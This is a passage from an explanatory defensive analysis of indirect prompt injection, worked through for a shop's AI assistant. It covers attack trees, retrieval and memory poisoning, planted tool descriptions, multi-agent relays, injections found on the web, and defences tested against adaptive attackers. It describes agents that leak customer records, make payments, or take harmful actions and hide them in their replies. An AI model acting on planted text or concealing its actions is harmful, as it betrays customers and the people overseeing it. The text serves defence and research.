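A cut set is a set of steps that, if blocked, make the goal unreachable. It has to include at least one step from every attack, because any attack it misses would still work. Jha, Sheyner and Wing call this a "critical set" in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*. Fault-tree engineers use "cut set" for nearly the opposite, a set of events that together cause the failure, and call the blocking kind a "path set". Anyone who uses fault-tree software for security work should check which kind it outputs.

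Vatn (2011), in *Finding minimal cut sets in combined event- and fault tree systems*, gives a way to get one from the other, which is to swap every AND with an OR and then list the combinations as before. This makes sense for the shop. To defeat an AND node, the defender needs to block only one of its children, whereas an OR node remains open until the defender has blocked them all. The swapped tree gives four minimal cut sets, meaning cut sets from which the defender can't leave anything out:

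- all four ways in: mail, web page, document and memory
- the model following planted text
- the planner's ability to query the order database
- all three ways out: mail, image address and web request

Partial measures leave some of the twelve attacks open:

| What the shop closes | Calculation | Attacks left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 × 1 × 1 × 3 | 12 |
| One way in | 3 × 1 × 1 × 3 | 9 |
| One exit | 4 × 1 × 1 × 2 | 8 |
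| One way in and one exit | 3 × 1 × 1 × 2 | 6 |
| Two exits | 4 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 4 |
| Every way in | 0 × 1 × 1 × 3 | 0 |
| Every exit | 4 × 1 × 1 × 0 | 0 |

How much safer the shop is with four possible attacks instead of twelve depends on how likely each attack was to work, so it isn't simply three times as safe. A stranger who can choose between attacks needs only one that works. If the chat window still loads images from anywhere, the stranger can send the same complaint as before, and closing the other two exits hardly hinders them.

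Two of the cut sets contain only one step, but neither step is easy to block completely. One is the order search, which the assistant needed to look up the cracked kettle. The other is the model following planted text. Its responses vary from run to run, so the team can't be sure that it will never do this.

Cut sets also help a team avoid overestimating the work needed to block attacks. Suppose blocking any single leaf takes one day's work. Someone who finds the quickest way to block each attack on the list and adds up the results will get twelve days. But one day is enough, because removing the order search stops all twelve attacks. Mauw and Oostdijk use the cost of defence as an example of a quantity that can differ between equivalent trees. The rule they consider adds the values for alternatives and takes the lowest value among joint steps. On the shop's tree it gives the smallest of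 4, 1, 1 and 3, which is one day, but on the flat list it gives twelve, because it counts the same block once per attack.

### Attack–defence trees

The table is correct only if a blocked step stays blocked. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) describes trees in which a team can attach a countermeasure to any node, then an attack on that countermeasure, and so on. In the paper's data centre example, attackers can guess passwords that are dictionary words, so the company requires complicated passwords, and staff then write them on notes or reuse them elsewhere. The company also hires a guard with keys to every room, whom burglars can bribe or rob.

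The shop could do the same with the exit by mail, where the countermeasure might be to have a staff member approve every message before it goes out. An attacker could get around this with planted text that leads the assistant to give an innocent reason for the message, which is the trust exploitation on OWASP's list. The shop could respond by having ordinary software, not the model, display the recipient and the attached records beside the approval button.

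If an attacker has some chance of getting the approval, the four attacks that send data out by mail each gain a fifth step but stay on the list, so the total is still twelve. The total falls to eight only if the attacker has no way around the control.

### Missing leaves

A tree includes only the attacks that somebody thought of. Schneier admits there is always a chance of having forgotten one, and recommends having other people add to the tree, repeating this several times, perhaps over months.

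The shop's diagram shows five sources that outsiders can write to and that feed the context, but its draft tree has only four ways in. The team left out order records because it thought of the database as something to protect, although customers can type a delivery note into it. Chu lists database records among the places where an attacker can plant text. Adding the fifth way in brings the total to 5 × 3 = 15 attacks. Blocking the original four entrances leaves three of these open, so those four are no longer a cut set, though the three exits still are. The team can get back to twelve attacks if the order search drops the delivery note and returns only fields whose format the software has checked.

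The step in which the model follows planted text may also be incomplete. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) treats planted instructions as the best-studied case of a broader problem, in which a model mistakes an outsider's data for some other part of the context. In the shop, a complaint might contain a passage that the model takes for the company's own record of a customer's email address. The assistant could then mail that customer's order details to the attacker without following any instruction. Adding this alternative gives 4 × 2 × 1 × 3 = 24 attacks, and a model that never followed planted instructions would stop only half of them.

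### Loops, shared steps and combined goals

Memory appears on the tree as one leaf, but a planted note is in memory only because the planner saved it during an earlier task, and the note's source text could also have come from memory. *AgentSys* (2026) calls this kind of persistence a critical aspect of indirect prompt injection in agents. Attack trees represent such loops badly. Mauw and Oostdijk don't allow cycles, and Kordy and colleagues allow only finite trees, although they note that an infinite tree could represent a recursive goal, such as getting the keys to a locked box that contains the keys.

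The team could follow the loop once and stop. Planted text arrives by mail, web page or document, the planner saves it, and a later task loads it. This makes the tree finite, but it removes the memory attacks from the list of minimal attacks. An attack through mail and memory includes every step of the attack through mail alone and also saves a note, so it is not minimal, and the count drops to nine. Memory is still a risk, because a note that the planner saved on Monday could cause a leak on Thursday even if the shop closed the other three ways in on Tuesday. The team can avoid this problem by keeping memory as a separate leaf that means a planted note is already there.

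The leaves are also not fully independent, because one tool can provide both a way in and a way out. The mail tool brings in complaints and can send out records, and the web tool brings in pages and can send out records in the addresses it requests. Removing the mail tool leaves six attacks. Removing the web tool as well leaves two, in which the planted text comes from a document or from memory and the records leave in an image address.

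Shared steps cause more trouble when attackers combine goals. Schneier gives each goal its own tree, and Nagaraja and Bahsi drew three, for interference with medical procedures, leaks of patient records and loss of access to the system. But a single complaint to the shop could ask for both the customer list and a refund. The refund alone requires one of the same four ways in, the model's compliance and a call to the refund tool, so its tree contains four attacks. Joining the two goals under an AND node pairs each of the 12 data thefts with each of the 4 refund attacks, giving 48 combinations. Most of these plant text in two places when one would do, and only twelve are minimal. Each of the twelve adds a refund call to one of the original data thefts, so an attacker who has already planned the theft can try for the refund with little extra effort, which separate trees would not show.

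Working up from the leaves can go wrong in this way whenever branches share a step. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show that finding a smallest attack is then NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast on every large case. A tree with nine leaves is still easy to solve, and their own method often works well on larger trees. Shared steps can also help the defender. Nagaraja and Bahsi point out that indirect prompt injection and poisoning of the medical knowledge base both depend on unchecked third-party content, so one control on that content could reduce both risks.

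### Attack graphs

An attack graph shows how a system changes during an attack instead of breaking down a goal. In Jha and colleagues' version, each node is a state of the system and each edge is an event, often an attacker's action, that leads to another state. A planted note in memory would be part of the state when Thursday's task begins. Software can generate the graph from a model of the system, and the result covers every attack that the model allows. But the graph can be too large for a team to discuss around a whiteboard. Jha and colleagues' enlarged example had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges, even though the network was still small.

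Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, adapted the graph generator MulVAL to systems with several agents. An analyst lists the agents, the channels between them (including memory that lasts from one run to the next) and the known weaknesses of each model, and MulVAL applies rules to derive the attacks. In tests on a trip planner and an email responder, it produced the multi-step attacks the researchers had in mind. They had written the rules for those attacks themselves, however, so the result is little evidence that the method would find an attack nobody had thought of. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) also builds on MulVAL and aims to automate more of the work, but it leaves measuring the accuracy of the generated rules to future research.

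## How planted content reaches the agent

Every attack in the shop's attack tree needs planted text to enter the context. This takes four steps: someone writes the text, a program stores it, something selects it during a task, and the program adds it to the context. The attacker directly controls only the writing. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, calls such attacks passive because the attacker cannot control whether or when an agent reads the content.

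The other three steps are nearly automatic for an emailed complaint. The inbox stores the mail, a staff member asks the assistant to deal with it, and the mail tool puts it in the context. A passage planted in a supplier's manual is less likely to reach the assistant. Staff have to file the manual, a search program has to index it, and somebody has to ask a question that brings up that passage instead of thousands of others.

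### How a document search selects text

When staff file a document, the shop's search program splits it into passages and turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers. A model trained for the purpose chooses the numbers so that texts about similar things get similar lists. When the assistant searches, the program turns the query into an embedding too and compares it with every passage, usually by cosine similarity:

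sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The score is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The program then returns the k passages with the highest scores, which is called top-k selection.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a staff member asks whether a copper kettle is still under guarantee, and the query's embedding is (0.8, 0.6). Every vector here has length 1, so the score is the dot product q · d. The guarantee terms score 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.96.

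| Passage | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee terms for kettles | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.96 |
| Kettle manual | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 |
| Refund policy | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.80 |
| Supplier's pan brochure, with planted text | (0.00, 1.00) | 0.60 |
| Staff holiday rota | (−0.60, 0.80) | 0.00 |

If k is 2, the search returns the guarantee terms and the kettle manual. The planted text has no effect on this task, even if the model would have obeyed it. If the supplier had instead put the same text in a leaflet about kettle guarantees, with an embedding of about (0.72, 0.69), the leaflet would score 0.99, come first and push the kettle manual out of the results.

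An attacker who depends on a search therefore has to guess what people will ask. If the shop had set k to 4, though, the pan brochure would have reached the model despite being a poor match. A larger k helps the assistant find scattered information, but it also gives irrelevant planted text more chances to reach the model.

### PoisonedRAG

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from passages that a search retrieves. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of planting text in such a system. They reasoned that the search must retrieve the planted text for the target question, and that the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. They built each text from two parts, one for each condition. The texts stated false facts and contained no instructions, so the study is more about how planted text gets retrieved than about indirect prompt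 injection.

In the main experiment, the researchers added five planted texts for each target question to a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. The search returned five passages per question. The attacker could not see the collection or query the model. Even so, Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the 100 target questions.

A text that only repeated the question was retrieved every time but produced the attacker's answer for just 3% of questions. Text optimised only to steer the model was never retrieved and succeeded for 2%. On a different set of questions, plain false statements did as well as texts that combined a part for retrieval with a part for steering the model, because the statements already resembled the questions closely enough for the search to find them. An attacker may therefore not need to add anything to a text to get it retrieved.

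The experiment favoured the attacker. The search returned five passages and the attacker had planted five texts for each question, so planted text made up 96% of what the model read. The result is weak evidence of what happens when one planted passage appears among four genuine ones. The attacker also knew the exact question in advance, and the models tested are now several generations old.

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) studies the harder case of a single planted text and extends it to agents. Its experiments measure retrieval first, then the effect on the whole system. Once retrieved, the text could consistently take over the system's behaviour, including its use of tools.

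### Memory carried between tasks

Planted text can also reach an agent through its memory, but the memory system first has to save something from the text, and a later task then has to load it. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured these two steps separately, along with whether the assistant acted on the saved text. Their attacker controlled a document that the user shared with the assistant, but had no access to the memory or to later conversations.

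When the model managed its own memory, the success rate for planting notes meant to change how an agent used its tools ranged from 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97% for GPT-5.4. Retrieval varied much less between models and depended mainly on the later task. A separate model that picked relevant notes retrieved 94–98% of the planted ones when the task was related and 13–18% when it was not. For the shop, a false note about refunds would therefore surface mostly when someone was asking for a refund, which is when an attacker would want it.

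Once an agent had retrieved the note for a related task, it acted on the note 60–89% of the time, depending on the model. (The paper's introduction mislabels this range as the retrieval rate.) Multiplying the rates for saving, retrieving and acting on the note gives a rough estimate of how often the whole attack succeeds. The result is about 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60) and about 67% for DeepSeek V4-Pro (0.885 × 0.95 × 0.80), close to the range of 3–66% that Pulipaka and colleagues report for complete attacks on related tasks. Almost all of Sonnet's advantage came from rarely saving the note. Once a planted note was in its memory, Sonnet was not much safer than the other models.

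The memory system also affects whether planted text is stored. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) gave agents a series of ordinary tasks, planted a text in a tool result during the first, and followed it through five memory systems. Four systems each stored some form of the text in about 98% or more of runs. The fifth, Mem0, did so in 61%, perhaps because it uses a model to extract facts and drops the rest. The study helps fill the gap that Chu's survey found in tests of attacks across sessions.

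Whether a system stored planted text did not reliably predict whether the text was later retrieved or acted on. A system called A-MEM retrieved planted text in 90% of later tasks, whereas Graphiti did so in only 33%. In one run the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the text word for word, but its search returned short facts that left it out. Even when agents retrieved a planted text, they carried out the attacker's aim in only about a quarter of those tasks or fewer if the researchers had not optimised the text.

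The attack became harder when Yang and colleagues repeated the test after loading about 50 sessions of harmless conversation into memory. In one system, Letta, the agent retrieved the planted content in 8% of later tasks, down from 56%, and no later attack succeeded. But with another, Memora, the agent still did what the attacker wanted in at least one later task in 45% of runs. A shop can't rely on other stored conversations as a defence, though a long-serving assistant may be somewhat harder to attack this way than a new one.

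### Tool descriptions and other agents

The shop's other channels differ in who can write to them, what selects the text and how long it stays available.

| Channel | Who can write it | What selects it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Anyone with the support address | A request to deal with the mail | Usually one task |
| Web page | The publisher, and anyone who can post there | The address the planner opens, often from search results | Until someone edits the page |
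| Company document | Staff, and suppliers whose files they keep | A similarity search | Until staff remove it from the index |
| Tool result | Anyone who can write the data behind the tool | The tool call | As long as the record exists |
| Tool description | The tool's maker | Nothing; the program loads it every time | Until the shop removes the tool or the maker changes it |
| Memory | The planner, and so anyone whose text it has read | A memory search, or automatic loading | Possibly months |
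| Another agent's message | That agent, and anyone whose text it has read | The exchange between the agents | One task, unless an agent saves it |

Developers easily overlook tool descriptions because they look like part of the software. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that attackers can place instructions in an agent's tools as well as in its data. The program puts each tool's description in the context so that the planner can select the right one. This is harmless while the shop writes all five descriptions itself. If it installs a plugin from the courier, though, the courier's description enters the context on every task without a search, including tasks unrelated to deliveries. Staff who see only the tool's name would have no reason to look at the description.

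The shop has a single agent, but many companies connect several. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested how this affects 18 models that were current in July 2025. In one set-up, an agent with command-line access searched a collection containing a document with hidden instructions to install malicious software. In another, the agent that read the document had no such access and had to pass the request to a second agent that had it. Fifteen of the 18 models ran the software in the first set-up. All 18 ran it in the second, including the three that had refused when the instructions came directly from the document.

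Lupinacci and colleagues tried six versions of the attack up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt worked. The percentages therefore measure how many models failed at least once, not how often the attacks succeeded. The second agent's only job was also to run whatever the first one sent it, so some of its obedience came from the design. The test still shows a real hazard, because developers do build agents this way. Output should be trusted no more than its least trusted input, so the second agent should have trusted the request no more than the document it came from, but the message did not include the request's origin.

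### What researchers have found in the wild

In 2026, several organisations searched the public web for planted instructions and found many. Finding such instructions on a page does not show that any agent read or obeyed them.

The most systematic count of planted instructions on the web is by Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion URLs from an October 2025 web crawl for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases. After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The true figure is probably higher, because a phrase search misses attacks that use other wording.

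Site operators had planted 80.6% of these instructions, often to confuse or turn away automated visitors. Another 17.6% were in material that others had supplied to a platform, such as job postings, and only 1.8% were in user comments and similar contributions. In tests with 13 models, smaller models reading pages as plain text had the highest compliance rate, at 8%.

Google searched several monthly editions of the same public archive and reported its findings in April 2026. Most of the planted instructions it found were pranks, attempts to improve a site's ranking, requests to leave the site alone, or guidance for AI summaries. A small number aimed to steal data or delete files, but these looked like experiments by individuals and did not use the more advanced methods published by researchers. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google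 gives no counts, so the rise could represent a handful of pages or thousands.

Security companies have concentrated on individual cases. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, described twelve in March 2026, including pages that tried to make agents buy shoes, donate money or delete a database. It separately describes a more elaborate case, first reported in December 2025, in which a scam advertisement contained 24 attempts to get an automated reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 calls this the first reported attack of its kind but knows of no confirmed success against an ad-checking system in use.

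Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published by the security company Forcepoint in April 2026, analyses ten more pages. Sewani writes that every case ends in a real-world action, but the examples show planted text and identify no victims. The companies' lists also overlap, so adding their totals would count some sites twice. A page requesting $5,000 is on both Unit 42's list and Forcepoint's, and the shoe shop reappears in a later report by Zscaler, another security company.

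Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* comes closest to showing harm. It describes two campaigns in which fraudulent sites met the web's version of the retrieval condition by using search-engine tricks to get found. One site posed as documentation for a programming library and asked visiting agents for a small payment. Zscaler sent its own test agent to the site, running it with 26 models, no spending limit and no real money, and 4 of the models made the payment.

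The site's cryptocurrency wallet had received real payments of larger sums, but none for the amount the site asked for, as SC Media also reported, and the page showed human visitors the same payment options. There is thus no evidence that an agent outside the laboratory paid. Yet OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public incident database, has an AI-generated summary stating that the campaigns caused financial losses. Incident counts drawn from such databases are therefore worth checking against the original reports.

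The absence of confirmed victims is limited reassurance, because successful attacks may leave no visible trace and companies have little reason to publicise them. These scans cover the web, which is the easiest channel to search, but not private inboxes, company documents or agents' memories, so the shop can't use them to estimate how much planted text arrives by mail.

### Controls on sources

The simplest control is to give the agent fewer places to read from. The shop's assistant opens web pages mainly to track parcels, so the web tool could accept only the courier's tracking address. The assistant could then no longer reach most of the pages that Khodayari and colleagues found, because the operators of those pages had planted the text themselves. It also couldn't look up a manufacturer's recall notice unless somebody had added the manufacturer's site to the allowed addresses.

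An approved site can still carry strangers' text. If the shop allowed a large marketplace, it would be allowing text from everyone who sells or posts reviews there. The list therefore works better with specific pages than with whole sites.

The shop should store the courier's correct address in the assistant's configuration, which also avoids relying on search rankings. In the second campaign that Zscaler studied, a fake site imitated a cryptocurrency service. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site as genuine when they also had the official one for comparison, but two accepted it under other conditions.

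Plugins need a similar check. Before installing one, a developer can read its description, save that exact version and have the program refuse any later change until someone has reviewed it. This takes little time for five plugins but would be a burden with thousands.

### Removing hidden text

Attackers often hide planted text from people by making it tiny, transparent or the same colour as the background, or by placing it in parts of a page that browsers don't display. A program can filter the page and give the agent only the text a person would see. About 70% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were in undisplayed parts of a page, and many of the rest were hidden visually, so this filter would remove a large share of planted instructions on the web.

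Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a laboratory test in which text hidden in an email's formatting took over an unprotected summariser. Reducing the email to its visible text would have prevented the attack.

Stripping hidden text doesn't stop every attack, because attackers don't have to hide their text. In Unit 42's data, 37.8% of planted text was in plain sight, sometimes in a page's footer, where few people look. An attacker who emails the shop has even less reason to hide text, since the assistant may be the first to open the mail. Stripping can also remove image descriptions written for blind readers, and a careless program may discard the page's structure as well. In tests by Khodayari and colleagues, models complied with planted instructions less often, at 0.2–1.1%, when pages kept their structural cues.

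### Recording where text came from

Provenance is a record of who wrote a piece of text, how it arrived and when. The shop could attach this record to each passage in its document index and each note in memory. Other software can then treat text differently depending on its source, for example by leaving suppliers' documents out of any search made while handling a refund. The record does not stop text that the model reads from affecting it.

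Notes are harder to label than documents because the planner writes them. The label on a note saved during the kettle complaint has to list every source in the context at the time, as well as the assistant as its author.

The record is most useful after an attack. Suppose the shop discovers that a complaint it handled on Monday was malicious. The shop will want to delete everything that came from the complaint, which may include more than the original note. Yang and colleagues found that agents sometimes wrote planted text back into memory while working on later tasks. In A-MEM, about 40% of the later tasks that retrieved planted text retrieved at least one of these copies. Without a record linking the copies to the complaint, somebody would have to find them by reading the notes or wipe the whole memory, including the useful things the assistant had learned.

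### Reviewing what enters an index or memory

A shop could also inspect text before storing it. Searching for suspicious phrases takes little compute but produces many false alarms, because people who write about these attacks quote the same phrases. Google found that most matches from a simple search were harmless. Khodayari and colleagues checked their 27,860 matches from the web crawl and found that fewer than half were real.

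A model can detect planted text better than a phrase search because it can take meaning into account. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, the best scanning model was good at locating planted passages in documents. Telling the assistant not to save anything that outside text asked it to remember was less reliable. With an optimised version of that instruction, Kimi K2.6 saved 6.2% of planted notes, down from 95%, but the share rose to 64.6% when the researchers let an attacker revise the attack against the defence. The shop should therefore treat a low rate measured against a fixed set of attacks as a best case.

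Restricting what memory can hold is more reliable than judging each note. If the shop let the assistant save only a customer's preferred contact method, chosen from a short list, a complaint could not plant a false refund policy in memory. The shop could also keep each customer's notes separate, so that text from one customer's mail never loads during another's case, and delete notes after a fixed period. The assistant could then no longer save general lessons, such as where the courier's website lists damage, but a staff member could add those to its standing instructions.

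Human review is practical for company documents because suppliers send only a few manuals a month. The reviewer needs to read the text that the search program extracts, since a manual can contain words that don't show on the printed page. But reviewing hundreds of complaints every day before the assistant opens them would take most of the time the assistant was meant to save.

### Why the shop can't close the mail channel

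None of these controls can exclude the shop's most exposed source, the support address, which has to accept mail from strangers because any of them might be a customer. A list of approved senders would shut out new customers, and accepting mail only from known customers would still admit anyone who places a small order. Provenance adds little, because the shop already knows that a stranger wrote the mail.

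Selection gives no protection either, because the assistant opens a complaint when a staff member asks it to, whereas a planted document has to compete with other passages for a place in search results. A filter can't simply remove instructions, since complaints normally contain them. Customers ask for refunds, tell the shop to use a different address, and sometimes ask it to disregard an earlier message because the missing part has turned up, and a dishonest request may use the same words as an honest one.

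Gavish says that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on", and the attack tree so far supports this. Even if the shop closed off web pages, documents, memory and the delivery notes in its order records, three attacks would remain, one for each exit, all starting with an email to the support address.

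## Whether the model follows planted instructions

The three attacks that begin with an email to the shop's support address work only if the model acts on what the stranger wrote. The team's draft attack tree treats this as a single step, so blocking it would stop all three. Developers try to block this step by marking untrusted text, training the model to ignore instructions in that text, and running software that looks for signs of an attack. These controls have greatly reduced how often known attacks succeed, but attackers who adapt to them still get through.

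### Why the model can't enforce a boundary

A language model generates each token (a word or part of a word) from its whole context, and any label on the customer's mail is just more text in that context. The model usually gives the developer's instructions more weight, but only because it was trained to.

Databases can prevent SQL injection by deciding what a command will do before inserting the user's input. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that developers shouldn't expect a similar fix for language models, which have no such step. According to Superalign's summary, the NCSC warned that current architectures can't reliably separate data from instructions, so the problem may never be fully solved in the model itself. OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5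 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

This argument implies that a model cannot be guaranteed to ignore planted instructions, at least with current architectures, but it could still follow them very rarely. The argument also does not rule out designs that keep untrusted text away from the planner altogether.

The shop's assistant should also act on some of what customers write, whereas a database should never run any part of a visitor's name. The model has to treat a refund request as evidence of what the customer wants, without letting the customer decide what happens next. No marker in the text can determine how much the request should influence the model's actions.

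Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a way to measure the separation. They consider a model g that takes an instruction s and some data d. They then add a short extra request x, once to the data and once to the instruction, and compare the results:

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

D measures how much the model's possible outputs differ between the two cases, and E is the average over many combinations of s, d and x. A model that separates instructions from data well carries out x when it is part of the instruction and only processes it when it is part of the data, so the outputs differ and the score is high.

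Comparing all possible outputs is impractical, so the researchers chose extra requests whose answers contain a telltale word. They took the requests that a model carried out when they appeared in its instructions, and measured the share it ignored when they appeared in data. Suppose the shop's model carries out 90 of 100 such requests when a staff member writes them, and 60 of those 90 when they appear in a customer's mail. It ignores the other 30, so its separation score is 30/90, or 33%. The researchers also report the share carried out as instructions, 90% in this example, as a measure of utility, because a model that seldom carries out any request can still get a good separation score.

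None of the tested models achieved high separation. Rewording the prompt and fine-tuning the model either helped little or made it less useful. Those models are now old, and the extra requests were harmless and had not been tuned to make the model follow them. So although a low score is a bad sign, a high score is only weak evidence that a model would resist a determined attacker.

### Marking untrusted text

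A developer can mark untrusted text without access to the model's training. Spotlighting, a technique from Microsoft researchers, surrounds the text with special markers and tells the model not to obey anything inside them. Stricter versions insert a marker between words or encode the whole text, which makes the boundary harder to imitate. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the real task comes last. The shop could do both with a few lines of code, though the context would be slightly longer.

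Both do well against attacks that aren't designed to get around them. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks with planted attacks, these attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. Microsoft combines spotlighting with a detector called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

### Training on an instruction hierarchy

Only the model's developer, or someone with a copy of its weights, can change what the model has learned to do with marked text. Wallace and colleagues (2024), at OpenAI, proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy. The developer's instructions rank highest, then the user's, then text from tools and other outside sources. The model trains on examples in which these levels conflict, and learns to continue as if it had not read the lower-ranking instruction. In the shop, the standing instructions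 would outrank a staff member's, which would outrank any in a complaint.

OpenAI now trains its models against an automated attacker, GPT-Red. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which users tried to override higher-ranking instructions. Against indirect prompt injection, the average rate of resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell about eighteenfold.

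OpenAI also had the security company Gray Swan test the models. The chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra, only about a threefold improvement. The two tests use different counting methods, but the contrast between their results suggests that training against one family of attackers gives weaker protection against others.

### Fine-tuning on structured queries

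StruQ (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) combines marking with training. Ordinary software uses reserved markers to separate the instruction from the data, and removes any of those markers that an attacker has put in the data. The researchers fine-tune the model on examples in which the data section contains an instruction and the correct response ignores it.

Reserved markers copy half of the database's solution. The software can guarantee that a customer's mail contains no reserved marker, but it can't guarantee that the model will follow the markers, because that behaviour is learned.

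SecAlign, a later method, trains a model on pairs of responses to the same planted text. One response continues with the user's task, and the other follows the attacker's instructions. Training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. Meta's version, Meta SecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

### Detectors and probes

A detector is a separate model that reads incoming text, or the main model's output, and classifies it as safe or unsafe. Most are small language models fine-tuned on harmless text and known attacks. The shop could use one with any model it rents.

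False alarms are the main burden of running a detector. Suppose the shop gets 10,000 emails a month, one of which is an attack, and its detector flags 90% of attacks and 1% of honest mail. Staff would have to check about 100 honest emails a month for a 90% chance of catching the attack. A stricter setting would catch more attacks but delay more customers.

Some detectors test how the text affects a model instead of classifying the text. DataSentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has evidently diverted it. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's task in the second run with a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If the shop's assistant issued the same refund in both runs, the complaint must have prompted it, because the request in the second run didn't involve a refund. Running the agent twice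 roughly doubles the number of model calls.

A probe, in interpretability research, looks inside the main model. As the model reads a text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A researcher can train a simple classifier to recognise the activations that go with planted instructions:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is one list of activations, w and b are numbers learned from examples, and σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. The program flags the text if the score passes a threshold. Such a probe takes little extra compute because the model has already computed h, but the shop could not add one to a hosted model whose activations it can't see.

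Anthropic runs safeguards it calls prompt injection probes in many of its products. They inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag content that looks like an injected instruction. A detector that looks for instructions may not help against false data, such as a passage the model mistakes for the shop's own record of a customer's address.

### What happened when attackers adapted

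Low success rates on fixed attacks turned out to be poor evidence of security. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested twelve defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. They used adaptive attackers, who revise an attack after seeing how the defended system responds. Some were automated, and others were among the more than 500 participants in an online competition. Ten of the defences target prompt injection:

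| Defence | Type | Test cases in which an automated attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marking | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeating the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Fine-tuning | All |
| Meta SecAlign | Fine-tuning | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detector | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
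| Data Sentinel | Detector with a secret word | All |
| MELON | Detector with a second run | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

The other two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks and failed in at least 96% of cases. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these figures, because they tested each one on the benchmark used in its original paper.

The tests favoured the attackers, who had plenty of computing power. Against the detectors, the automated attacker also received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which someone emailing the shop would not see. The rates therefore show that these defences can fail, but not how much work it would take to break one in use. But human participants, who had less feedback, together broke every case in a subset of the tests, where the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

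The results also help explain why a model trained on a fixed set of attacks seems more robust than it is. Earlier research on image classifiers found that training made them robust only when software generated new attacks throughout, and only against the kinds of attack it generated. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to apply the same idea to language models.

Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as part of a defence, because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Stopping these is useful because the malicious instructions Google found on the public web did not use the more advanced published methods. But combining several detectors did not solve the problem.

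### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan ran a larger test of the models themselves, sponsored by AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, across 41 scenarios in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen.

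Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one successful attack against Gemini in all 37 scored scenarios, and against Opus in 13. Capability predicted robustness poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often.

In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it, so the headline rates understate how often agents took the harmful action. Gemini took it in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those its reply gave no sign of it, which gives the 8.5% headline rate. If nobody at the shop reads the assistant's replies closely, the 16% figure is more relevant.

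In other ways, the competition made attacks easier than usual. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. They also chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks happen.

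An attacker can prepare an attack without access to the shop's model. When the researchers reran successful attacks on other models, those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time, while those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Opus. A shop that chooses a robust model therefore avoids many attacks developed on weaker ones, but a method that works on the best model is likely to work on most of the others too.

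### Results for recent models

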